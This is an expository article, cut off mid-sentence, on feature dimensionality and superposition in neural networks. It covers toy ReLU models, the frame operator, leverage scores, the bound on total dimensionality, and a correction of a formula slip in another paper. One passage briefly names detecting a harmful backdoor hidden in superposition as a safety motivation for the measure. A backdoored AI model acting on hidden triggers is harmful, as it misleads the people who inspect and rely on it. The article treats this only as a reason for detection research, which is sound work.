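# Measuring the effective dimensionality of features and individual examples in neural network representations

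## Features, hidden vectors and the sharing of dimensions

A neural network layer turns every input into a fixed-length list of numbers. Inputs vary in far more ways than the list has entries. A language model, for example, has to represent names, grammar, topics, tone and much else. If a layer represents more properties, or features, than it has dimensions, the features must share dimensions. Here, a feature's effective dimensionality is how much of a dimension it gets. It is 1 for a feature with its own direction, a fraction for a feature that shares, and 0 for a feature the layer does not represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defined this measure for the features of small artificial networks. A few months later, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) extended it to single training examples.

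### Hidden vectors and features

The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations. Together they form the input's hidden vector, and the number of entries in that vector is the layer's width, m. We can picture a hidden vector as an arrow in a space with m axes, one for each neuron. A training set gives one hidden vector, h_i, for each example i. The language models in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) have widths between 768 and 4,096.

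A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve at this spot in the image". Researchers have not fully agreed on what counts as one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They tentatively preferred the third. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure among the activations that predicts a concept and causally influences it, but does not specify the structure's shape.

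Measures of a feature's dimensionality need a more definite assumption, namely that each feature corresponds to a direction. When feature i is active at strength x_i, it adds x_i times a fixed vector w_i to the hidden vector. With n features,

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n.

The vectors w_i are the feature vectors. They are the columns of a matrix W with m rows and n columns, so the sum can be written as h = Wx.

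The idea that networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it holds for some properties but not others. Early evidence for it came from arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, that responds to both mentions and pictures of the bridge. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A property laid out on a circle has no single vector w_i, so a measure built on w_i does not apply to it without modification.

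The answer can also depend on how one words the property. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while readouts of whether it held "my" piece or "yours" reached 99 percent.

### Sparsity, superposition and interference

A space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If there are m or fewer features, each can have its own perpendicular direction, and projecting the hidden vector onto w_i gives the strength of feature i without any contribution from the others. If there are more than m features, some of their vectors must overlap. Projecting onto w_i then also picks up a false signal, called interference, from every active feature whose vector is not perpendicular to w_i. A layer is in superposition when it represents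 more features than it has dimensions by letting their vectors overlap, despite the interference this causes.

For example, take a layer with two neurons and three feature vectors of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example. The dot product of any two of the vectors is −1/2. Suppose that an input contains only feature 1, at strength 1, so that the hidden vector is w_1. Its projections on the three feature vectors are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The reading for feature 1 is correct, and the other two are interference. If strengths are never negative, every negative reading can be replaced by zero. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks, does this. The readings are then 1, 0 and 0, which match the strengths of the three features in the input.

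The scheme gives wrong values when more than one feature is active. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features are recovered at half their true strength. With all three at strength 1, the vectors cancel and the hidden vector is zero, the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

The error therefore depends largely on how often features occur together, and so on their sparsity. The sparsity S of a feature is the probability that it is zero in a given input. If each of the three features is independently present in one input out of a hundred (S = 0.99), about 99 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain only one, and the plane handles these without error. But at S = 0.5, 57 percent of the non-empty inputs contain two or three features.

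Many properties of real data seem to be sparse. For example, most words in most texts have nothing to do with bridges. Templeton and colleagues fitted lists of up to 34 million candidate directions to the activations of one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word). About 65 percent of the directions in the longest list never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, so the 34 million should not be taken as a count of the model's own features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes sparsity in its hypothesis, which is that every representation is a matrix of directions times a list of non-negative strengths, at most K of which are nonzero.

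The number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, within a fixed tolerance, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, m. Unlike the plane, a layer with thousands of dimensions therefore has room for a very large number of features with only slight overlap between any two, although these overlaps add up when many features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie along perpendicular neuron axes and are then rotated together by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature vectors are still perpendicular and do not interfere. It therefore makes sense to measure sharing by the lengths of the feature vectors and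 the angles between them, which rotation does not change.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also make recovery a condition of superposition. Each feature in a set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover all of them to within a stated error. They showed that interference can be useful. Texts that contain "Christmas" tend to contain "December", and in their networks the overlap between the two words' vectors let the presence of one word help reconstruct the other.

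### The "ReLU output" model

Nobody has a list of the true features inside a real language model, and without one there is no checking whether a measure of sharing gives the right answer. Elhage and colleagues therefore chose the features first and trained a small network to store them. The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number simply is one feature. With probability S the number x_i is zero, and otherwise it is a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. (The even spread was an arbitrary choice, as Elhage and colleagues note.) The network squeezes the n numbers into m and then tries to restore them:

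h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Because the restoring step uses Wᵀ, the transpose of W, the vector that writes a feature into the hidden space also reads it out. The vector b holds one adjustable constant, or bias, for each feature. Multiplied out, the output for feature i is

x′_i = ReLU( ‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i ).

The first term inside the brackets is the signal and the sum is the interference. A negative bias can push small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it, but it also reduces the signal by the same amount. For a feature that the network has dropped, a positive bias makes the output an average value instead of zero.

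Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction,

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where the outer sum runs over inputs and I_i, the importance of feature i, sets how heavily mistakes on that feature count. Real tasks also depend on some properties more than on others, which is the reason for having the weights.

The ReLU makes all the difference to whether superposition pays. Without it, the loss comes down, apart from constant factors, to

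Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)².

The left-hand sum is the loss from representing features too weakly, and the right-hand sum is the loss from interference. For the three spokes in the plane, with all importances equal to 1, the left-hand sum is zero and the right-hand sum is six times 1/4, or 1.5. Shortening the three vectors lowers the total to 1 at best. Dropping one feature and giving each of the other two its own axis also gives a total of 1, so a purely linear network does no better by representing all three.

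With the ReLU, and with one feature active at full strength, the corresponding expression is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖w_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j)².

Negative dot products no longer add to the loss. With zero biases, the three spokes have a loss of 0, while dropping a feature still adds 1 to the loss. Inputs with several active features add further terms, but these matter less as the features become sparser.

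Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by training a network with two hidden dimensions on five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular vectors and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

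After training, the columns of W are the feature vectors, which makes the model a good test bed for measures of sharing. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still follows the 2022 set-up. Prieto and colleagues kept the network but replaced the random inputs with records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text, so the features are still known but co-occur as words do in real text. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to large networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still listed superposition among the core hypotheses of their field.

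### Two meanings of effective dimensionality

In much of the literature, "effective dimensionality" means the number of dimensions that a whole cloud of activations fills. One common measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the cloud along its principal axes. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. Another measure is the intrinsic dimension, which is the dimension of the possibly curved surface that the points lie on or near.

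Estimates of intrinsic dimension tend to be small. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports values mostly between 5 and 38, and *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds values orders of magnitude below widths of more than 3,500, with a peak in the middle layers. However, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that in almost all standard networks, the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. The usual estimates do rise in the early layers, so they cannot be measuring it.

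Even an exact measure of the dimensionality of the cloud of hidden vectors doesn't show how the features share the space. Suppose three layers of width 2 have independent, equally variable features. The first has two features on perpendicular axes, the second has three features 120 degrees apart, and the third has five in a regular pentagon. In all three layers the cloud spreads equally in every direction, so the participation ratio is exactly 2. But each feature's share of the space is 1 in the first layer, 2/3 in the second and 2/5 in the third. Feature dimensionality, which divides a feature vector's squared length by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors onto its direction, gives these shares. Because it gives a separate value for each feature, it can also identify a single feature that has a dimension to itself in a layer where the other features share theirs.

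That value is useful for interpreting a network. If a feature has a direction to itself, projecting onto that direction measures only that feature, and editing along it leaves the other features unchanged. If the feature shares dimensions with others, part of any reading may come from those features, and part of any edit will affect them.

For training examples, the same ratio is computed on the hidden vectors h_i and is instead meant to distinguish inputs that a network handles by combining widely used features from examples that it has memorized and given their own directions. In the LessWrong thread *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a co-author of the paper described the aim as telling "normal mechanisms" apart from "hard coded special cases which rarely activate". The motivation was partly safety. A harmful backdoor hidden in superposition among many harmless features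 would be such a special case, and an inspector would need to know whether it had become active or the input merely contained an unusual mixture of ordinary features.

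## How the dimensionality of a feature is computed

Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_f = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where ŵ_i = w_i / ‖w_i‖ is the vector of length 1 that points the same way as w_i, and j runs over all the features, including i itself.

The numerator, the squared length of the feature vector, measures how strongly the layer represents the feature. The ReLU output model multiplies x_i by this number when reconstructing it, so the number is close to 1 for a feature that the network reproduces well and close to 0 for one that it has dropped.

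The denominator measures how crowded the feature's direction is. To compute it, we project every feature vector in the layer onto the direction of w_i, square the results and add them up. The term for j = i is ‖w_i‖² again, so the formula can also be written as

D_f = ‖w_i‖² / ( ‖w_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} (ŵ_i · w_j)² ).

D_f is the fraction of the total squared length along feature i's direction that comes from feature i itself. It is 1 if the other features contribute nothing along that direction, and 1/2 if together they contribute as much as feature i does.

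### Worked examples

If all the vectors have length 1, the numerator is 1 and each projection is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The denominator is then 1 plus the sum of the squared cosines for the other features.

| Arrangement of unit vectors | Cosines with the other vectors | Denominator | D_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair (opposite directions) | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
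| Triangle in a plane | −1/2, twice | 1 + 2/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron in three dimensions | −1/3, three times | 1 + 3/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon in a plane | 0.309, twice; −0.809, twice | 1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Two vectors at 60 degrees | 1/2 | 1 + 1/4 = 5/4 | 4/5 |

For unit vectors, we can read the denominator as the number of features per dimension. The pentagon has five features in two dimensions, or 2.5 per dimension, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. The other shapes that small networks learn follow the same rule.

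The two vectors at 60 degrees do not use the plane fully. Each has a dimensionality of only 0.8, although two vectors in a plane could each have a dimensionality of 1. Because they are less than 90 degrees apart, their total squared length along the line halfway between them is three times their total squared length at right angles to it.

Squaring the projections removes their signs, so two unit vectors at 120 degrees also get 0.8 each, and two features with identical vectors get 1/2 each, just like an antipodal pair. If the vectors are identical, the hidden vector depends only on the sum of the two strengths, so no decoder can recover which feature was active. With an antipodal pair and non-negative strengths, however, a ReLU can separate the two features whenever only one is active.

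The sum also doesn't show how many features share a direction. If a unit vector has a dot product of 0.1 with each of a hundred others, the denominator is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 and the vector's dimensionality is 1/2, again the same as in an antipodal pair.

When the lengths differ, longer vectors get larger shares. Take a short vector of length ε that is parallel to a unit vector. Along their common direction the two vectors have projections ε and 1, so the short one has

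D_f = ε² / (1 + ε²)

and the unit vector has 1 / (1 + ε²). At ε = 0.1 these are about 0.01 and 0.99. The effect is milder if the vectors are not parallel. Doubling the length of one vector in the triangle raises its dimensionality from 2/3 to 4/4.5, or 0.89, and lowers that of each of the others to 1/2.25, or 0.44.

### Capacity and other equivalent forms

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by ‖w_i‖² removes the unit vector:

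D_f = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)².

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) named this quantity capacity and studied how training divides a limited supply of it among features. Shi and colleagues show that capacity and feature dimensionality are the same quantity, so results about one apply to the other.

The dot products in this form are the entries of the Gram matrix M = WᵀW, which has one row and one column per feature. The squares in row i add up to the i-th diagonal entry of M², so

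D_f = (M_ii)² / (M²)_ii.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give this form and another that uses the frame operator F = WWᵀ. This m-by-m matrix records how much squared length the feature vectors put in each direction of the hidden space. The denominator of the original definition is the amount in the direction of w_i:

D_f = ‖w_i‖² / (ŵ_iᵀ F ŵ_i).

The frame operator is often much smaller than the Gram matrix. For 160 features in a layer of width 20, the frame operator has 400 entries and the Gram matrix has 25,600.

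Ivanov and colleagues use an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle of unit vectors in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" are an antipodal pair on the remaining axis. The frame operator is diagonal, with entries 3/2, 3/2 and 2. The squared projections of the features onto any unit direction in the plane sum to 3/2, so rock, paper and scissors each have dimensionality 2/3. Along the remaining axis the sum is 2, so heads and tails each have dimensionality 1/2. The plane and the axis are perpendicular, so neither group affects the other's dimensionality.

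Many other ratios would also fall from 1 to 0 as a direction became more crowded. One reason to prefer this one is its connection to squared error. Rearranging the capacity form gives

Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)² = ‖w_i‖⁴ (1/D_f − 1).

The left-hand side, summed over all features, is the interference term in the loss of a purely linear network with equal importances. For the triangle, the right-hand side is 3/2 − 1 = 1/2 for each feature, so the total is 1.5, as found earlier.

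Scherlis and colleagues used this relation in a different toy model, which squares its hidden activations and has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. They found that interference affects the expected loss only through the features' lengths and capacities, so the individual angles make no further difference. They also noted that their more general argument about how training allocates capacity works for any measure of capacity that meets two conditions. Giving a feature more capacity must never increase the loss, and some weight matrix must be able to achieve each permitted allocation.

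### Dimensionality as a squared correlation

Scherlis and colleagues also give D_f a statistical meaning. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Encode them as h = Wx and read them out with Wᵀ, without a bias or a ReLU. The reading for feature i is

y_i = Σ_j (w_i · w_j) x_j.

Only the term j = i is correlated with x_i, so the covariance of x_i and y_i is ‖w_i‖². The variance of y_i is Σ_j (w_i · w_j)², since the variances of uncorrelated terms add. The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

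ρ² = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)² = D_f.

So D_f is the fraction of the variance in a feature's reading that comes from the feature itself. In the pentagon, this fraction is 40 percent, and the remaining 60 percent is interference from the other four features.

The assumptions can be relaxed slightly. The features can have any means, because adding a constant to a feature changes neither variances nor covariances. Their variances only need to be equal. The ReLU output model meets these conditions if all features are independent and equally sparse, in which case the result holds for its readings before the bias and the ReLU.

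A feature's dimensionality no longer equals its squared correlation if some features vary more than others. For example, if the two features of an antipodal pair have variances of 1 and 1/4, the squared correlations are 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and (1/4)/(1/4 + 1) = 0.2, but both dimensionalities are still 1/2. D_f depends only on the weights, and the weights alone do not show how often a feature occurs or how much it varies.

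The result also depends on the readout, and Wᵀ is not always the best linear one. In the 60-degree example, the two vectors lie in a plane and are not collinear, so W is invertible. Reading out with the inverse of W recovers both features exactly, giving a squared correlation of 1, compared with 0.8 for Wᵀ.

Scherlis and colleagues describe an alternative capacity that gives 1 here. They stretch the hidden space until the feature vectors' squared components along any direction they span sum to one, then take the squared length of the stretched w_i. They suspected, but had not checked algebraically, that this equals the squared correlation under the best linear readout. It does, and if F is invertible, both quantities equal w_iᵀ F⁻¹ w_i.

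The alternative's drawback is that it can jump. For two unit vectors in a plane at an angle θ, each feature has D_f = 1/(1 + cos² θ), which falls smoothly to 1/2 as θ shrinks to 0. The alternative stays at 1 until the vectors coincide, then drops to 1/2. At θ = 0.01°, it would still assign each feature a full dimension, even though very slight noise in the hidden vector would ruin the readout.

A nonlinear decoder can do much better than D_f suggests. Shi and colleagues work through an antipodal pair in one dimension in which each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance whatever the value of p, in agreement with D_f = 1/2. A ReLU readout makes a mistake only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Dividing this error by the feature's variance, p(1 − p), shows that the ReLU readout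 explains a fraction

1 − p/(1 − p)

of the variance. For p = 0.01 this is 99 percent. It falls to one half at p = 1/3, and for more frequent features the linear readout is the better of the two. A dimensionality of 1/2 therefore says little about how well a network can recover a sparse feature if a ReLU follows.

### Why the length of the vector also matters

D_f lies between 0 and 1, because the denominator contains the numerator plus terms that cannot be negative. Rotating the hidden space does not change D_f, and neither does multiplying all the feature vectors by the same number, because that number cancels. The second property is useful because the vectors in trained networks rarely have length exactly 1. For example, the vectors in the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained are slightly longer than 1 to compensate for a negative bias, but lengthening them all equally leaves the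 dimensionalities at 2/5.

The formula gives 0/0 for a zero vector, so Scherlis and colleagues set its dimensionality to 0 by convention. They point out that dimensionality also approaches 0 as a vector shrinks to zero along almost every direction. If the other feature vectors span the hidden space, any very short vector overlaps with some of them, and its dimensionality shrinks in proportion to its squared length.

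The exception is a short vector that is perpendicular to all the others. Suppose that a layer of width 3 has two features with unit vectors on the first two axes, and a third feature with a vector of length 0.001 on the last axis. No other feature has any length along that axis, so the third feature has

D_f = 0.001² / 0.001² = 1,

the same as the other two. Yet before the bias and the ReLU, the ReLU output model would return this feature at a millionth of its true strength, and for practical purposes has dropped it. The correlation reading explains the high score. The output is tiny but exactly proportional to the feature, and a correlation does not depend on scale.

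A feature with D_f close to 1 does not share its direction with other features, but the layer may still represent it too weakly to be useful. Reports of D_f should therefore include ‖w_i‖².

### What happens without the unit vector

The two forms of the formula look alike, and it is easy to mix them up. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, prints the measure as

‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

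which has the numerator of the original definition and the denominator of the capacity form. This expression equals D_f divided by ‖w_i‖². It agrees with D_f for vectors of length 1, but gives too high a value for shorter vectors and too low a value for longer ones.

Bal's code passed its automated tests of the measure. Two of the tests used perpendicular unit vectors, which should score 1, and an antipodal pair of unit vectors, which should score 1/2, but both formulas give these values. Two perpendicular vectors of length 2 would have distinguished the two formulas, since D_f is 1 for each vector and the printed formula gives 1/4.

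Another test did use a short vector, (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), alongside the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Bal reports a score of 1.0 for it and concludes that the measure cannot tell a dropped feature from a represented one. The printed formula does give 1.0, because the numerator and the denominator are both about 2 × 10⁻¹². But under the original definition, the projections of the two unit vectors onto the short vector's direction have squares of 1/2 each. The denominator is therefore almost exactly 1, and

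D_f ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹².

The original measure correctly shows that the layer has dropped this feature. Bal's advice to check the vector's length as well is still sound, but that check is needed when a short vector is isolated, and this feature's vector lies between two long ones.

The slip appears to have affected the results for trained networks as well. Bal trained the ReLU output model with 20 hidden dimensions on up to 160 equally important features, with three random starts per setting, and counted a feature as having a dedicated dimension if its score was above 0.9. With 160 features that were never zero, every feature scored above 0.9. These scores cannot be D_f, because the dimensionalities in a layer add up to at most its width, here 20. But the printed formula gives exactly 1 for every feature whenever the frame operator is the identity matrix, meaning the feature vectors together put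 one unit of squared length in every direction. The average D_f in such a layer is 20/160, or 1/8.

With the same 160 features at a sparsity of 0.99, the scores were about 0.08. Bal's procedure treats a feature that scores below 0.1 as possibly dropped. But the mean squared length was 1.40, more than that of a unit vector, and the reconstruction error was low, so the network had clearly kept the features. Bal called this a third regime, "diffuse sharing", in which each feature overlaps slightly with very many others, and left open whether it was already known.

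If the scores came from the printed formula, multiplying them by the squared length recovers D_f:

1.40 × 0.08 ≈ 0.11.

This estimate uses rounded averages, and an exact figure would need the trained weights. Still, 0.11 is above the 0.1 threshold and close to 20/160 = 0.125, the value each feature would have if all 160 shared the 20 dimensions equally. The overlaps may well be as widely spread as Bal describes, but the low score that set these features apart seems to come mostly from the missing unit vector. With the original formula, they would have counted as ordinary features in superposition.

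## Why the dimensionalities add up to at most the width

The dimensionalities in a triangle of unit vectors add up to 3 × 2/3 = 2, those in a tetrahedron to 4 × 3/4 = 3, and those in a pentagon to 5 × 2/5 = 2. In each case the total is the number of dimensions that the vectors span. The two vectors at 60 degrees span a plane, but their dimensionalities add up to only 1.6. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities in their trained networks seem to add up to the number of hidden dimensions when the features are "packed efficiently", but they did not specify what that meant.

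Later that year, Scherlis and colleagues proved that the sum of the dimensionalities cannot exceed the width and worked out for which weight matrices the two are equal. In 2026, Ivanov and colleagues gave a shorter proof that uses the eigenvalues of the frame operator.

### Dimensionality as an average over eigenvalues

The total squared length of the feature vectors along a unit vector u is uᵀFu, where F = WWᵀ is the frame operator. Because F is symmetric, it has m mutually perpendicular unit eigenvectors u_1, …, u_m, which it scales without turning, so F u_k = λ_k u_k. The eigenvalue λ_k is the total squared length along u_k, so it measures how crowded that direction is.

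A feature vector usually has some length along several of these directions. The fraction of its squared length along u_k is

p_ik = (u_k · w_i)² / ‖w_i‖².

For each feature these fractions add up to 1, so they can serve as weights. Ivanov and colleagues call the resulting distribution of weight over eigenvalues the feature's spectral measure. The crowding along the feature's own direction is the weighted average of the eigenvalues, which gives

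D_f = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_k p_ik λ_k.

For the pair at 60 degrees, one eigenvector lies halfway between the two vectors and has eigenvalue 3/2, and the other is perpendicular to it and has eigenvalue 1/2. Each feature vector is 30 degrees from the halfway line, so its weights on the two eigenvectors are 3/4 and 1/4. The weighted average of the eigenvalues is 9/8 + 1/8 = 5/4, so D_f = 4/5. In the triangle, both eigenvalues are 3/2, so the average is 3/2 whatever the weights.

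### Leverage scores and the proof

Averaging the reciprocals of the eigenvalues gives a second quantity, the leverage score:

ℓ_i = ‖w_i‖² Σ_k p_ik / λ_k = w_iᵀ F⁺ w_i.

Here F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F, which has the same eigenvectors as F but replaces each nonzero eigenvalue with its reciprocal and leaves zero eigenvalues at zero. The sum skips directions with λ_k = 0 because no feature vector has a component along them. Statisticians use the same formula in linear regression to measure how far one data point is from the rest.

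A feature's dimensionality is never larger than its leverage score. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ a_k b_k)² ≤ (Σ a_k²)(Σ b_k²) for any two lists of numbers. If we take a_k = √(p_ik λ_k) and b_k = √(p_ik / λ_k), each product a_k b_k is p_ik, and these add up to 1. Therefore

1 ≤ (Σ_k p_ik λ_k)(Σ_k p_ik / λ_k).

Dividing by the first factor and multiplying by ‖w_i‖² gives D_f ≤ ℓ_i.

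The leverage scores have a fixed total. Written out, ℓ_i is the sum of (u_k · w_i)² / λ_k over the directions k. If we add this up over all features, the numerators for a given direction total λ_k, because that is what the eigenvalue measures. Each direction with a nonzero eigenvalue thus contributes exactly 1. The number of such directions is the rank of W, the number of dimensions that the feature vectors span, so

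Σ_i D_f ≤ Σ_i ℓ_i = rank(W) ≤ m.

The leverage score is the same as the alternative capacity of Scherlis and colleagues. The inequality D_f ≤ ℓ_i therefore means that the squared correlation from the readout Wᵀ cannot exceed that from the best linear readout.

For the pair at 60 degrees, the average reciprocal eigenvalue is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2 = 1, so both leverage scores are 1 and add up to the rank, 2. The dimensionalities add up to only 1.6. The difference, 0.4, is the total squared correlation lost across both features by using Wᵀ instead of the inverse of W.

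### When the total reaches the rank

For the total to equal the rank, every feature must have D_f = ℓ_i. The two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality are equal only if the two lists are proportional. Here, that means λ_k must be the same for every direction along which the feature has any length. If λ is the common value, then

F w_i = λ w_i,

so the feature vector is itself an eigenvector of F. The total reaches the rank if and only if this holds for every feature that the layer represents. To reach the width, W must also have rank m.

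The condition is easy to check by hand, because F w_i is the sum of all the feature vectors, each multiplied by its dot product with w_i. In the triangle, F w_1 = w_1 − ½(w_2 + w_3). The three vectors add up to zero, so this equals (3/2) w_1, as required. For the pair at 60 degrees, F w_1 = w_1 + ½ w_2, which points in a different direction from w_1.

Ivanov and colleagues show that, under this condition, the features fall into groups by eigenvalue, and each group spans a subspace perpendicular to those of the other groups. This is because eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular if their eigenvalues differ, so features with different eigenvalues cannot interfere. Within their subspace, the features in a group have the same total squared length, λ, along every direction.

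Mathematicians call a set of vectors with this property a tight frame. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a tight frame that spans the whole space by the equation WWᵀ = A·I, where I is the identity matrix and A is a positive number. Any hidden vector h can then be reconstructed as h = (1/A) Σ_i (h · w_i) w_i. For the triangle, A is 3/2.

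Inside a group, the dimensionality simplifies to

D_f = ‖w_i‖² / λ,

so each feature's share is proportional to its squared length. The squared lengths in the group add up to λ times the dimension of its subspace, and the shares therefore add up to that dimension, which is a whole number. In the layer with rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails, the shares add up to 2 in the plane and to 1 on the remaining axis.

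A tight frame can be a poor arrangement for telling features apart. Suppose four features have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The frame operator is twice the identity, each dimensionality is 1/2 and the total is 2, the maximum in a plane. But the first two features have identical vectors, and so do the last two. Dimensionality doesn't determine the shape either. As Ivanov and colleagues point out, eight vectors at the corners of a cube each have dimensionality 3/8, and so do eight vectors in a square antiprism, made by turning one face of the cube by 45 degrees.

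### The same structure in the weight matrix

Scherlis and colleagues found these groups in 2022 by looking at the form of W. They call a weight matrix efficient if its capacities add up to the full width. A matrix R is semiorthogonal if RRᵀ = I, which means its rows are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. They proved that W is efficient exactly when rotating the hidden space and reordering the features can make it block diagonal, with each block a multiple of a semiorthogonal matrix.

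If a block is c times R, multiplying it by its transpose gives c² times the identity, so each block is a tight frame in its own subspace. The blocks can be smaller than the groups formed by eigenvalue. For example, two antipodal pairs of unit vectors on perpendicular axes all have eigenvalue 2, so they belong to one group, but each pair is its own block.

Scherlis and colleagues also proved that a single block can divide up its dimensions in any way we like, as long as every share lies between 0 and 1 and the shares have the right total. For example, three features can have shares of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 of a plane if their vectors are approximately

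(0.894, 0), (0.316, 0.707) and (−0.316, 0.707).

The vectors' squared first entries add up to 1, as do their squared second entries, and the products of the two entries add up to 0. The frame operator is therefore the identity, and each share is the squared length of its vector. The two shorter vectors are 48 degrees apart, and the line through each makes a 66-degree angle with the line through the long one. Shorter vectors in a block have to lie closer together to keep the total the same in every direction.

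If we lengthen one vector in a block and adjust the others to keep the matrix efficient, that feature's share grows and its vector moves closer to perpendicular to the rest. When the share reaches 1, the vector is perpendicular to the others and splits off as a new block. After that, its length can change without affecting any dimensionality.

In one large block, the shares can take any values, but those values determine the vectors' lengths up to a common factor. With many small blocks, the shares in each block must add up to a whole number, but the network can scale each block separately. Scherlis and colleagues found one large block of shared features in their quadratic model, while Elhage and colleagues often found many small ones in their networks. Small blocks should be easier to interpret, because a feature interferes only with the few others in its block.

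### Reducing interference leads to the same condition

The eigenvector condition also turns up in pure mathematics, in the study of how to spread vectors out. *Cross Frame Potential* (2022) describes a quantity called the frame potential, by analogy with potential energy in physics. It is the sum of all the squared dot products,

Σ_i Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

and it equals the trace of F², which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For a given total squared length, it is smallest exactly when the vectors form a tight frame. The triangle has the smallest possible value for three unit vectors in a plane, 9/2.

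*A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames* (2014) considers vectors fixed at unit length. At any local minimum of the frame potential, where no small turn of the vectors lowers it, each vector must be an eigenvector of F. The paper then proves that every local minimum is also global.

For n unit vectors, the frame potential is n plus the interference term in the loss of a purely linear network with equal importances. So if no small changes in the vectors' directions can reduce their interference, the arrangement also reaches the bound on the total dimensionality. But an arrangement can reach the bound without minimizing interference. For example, the layer with rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails reaches it with a frame potential of 8.5, while the minimum for five unit vectors in three dimensions is 25/3, or about 8.33.

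This is only a partial reason to expect trained networks to come near the bound, because the ReLU output model can also change the lengths of its vectors, and negative dot products add little to its loss when features are sparse.

### How close trained toy models come

Scherlis and colleagues proved that their quadratic model reaches the bound when its loss is as low as possible. In that model, giving any feature more capacity always lowers the loss, so the best solution uses all the available capacity. There is no such proof for the ReLU output model, so Ivanov and colleagues tested by experiment whether it reaches the bound.

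The 3,200 training runs used 1,024 equally important features and covered 32 widths from 16 to 512 and 50 levels of sparsity from 0 to 0.99, with two random starts for each combination. In every run, the dimensionalities added up to approximately the width. The weight matrix had full rank at every sparsity, but the totals fell slightly below the width when the features were very sparse.

Since the rank was full, unused dimensions cannot explain the shortfall. Ivanov and colleagues define the slack of a feature as σ_i = 1 − D_f/ℓ_i, the fraction by which its dimensionality falls short of its leverage score. With full rank, the shortfall is exactly

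m − Σ_i D_f = Σ_i ℓ_i σ_i.

The shortfall must therefore come from feature vectors that spread over directions with different eigenvalues. In the pair at 60 degrees, each feature has a leverage score of 1 and a slack of 0.2, and the two slacks add up to the missing 0.4.

How much slack a feature can have depends on how far apart its eigenvalues are. If they lie between λ_min and λ_max, then

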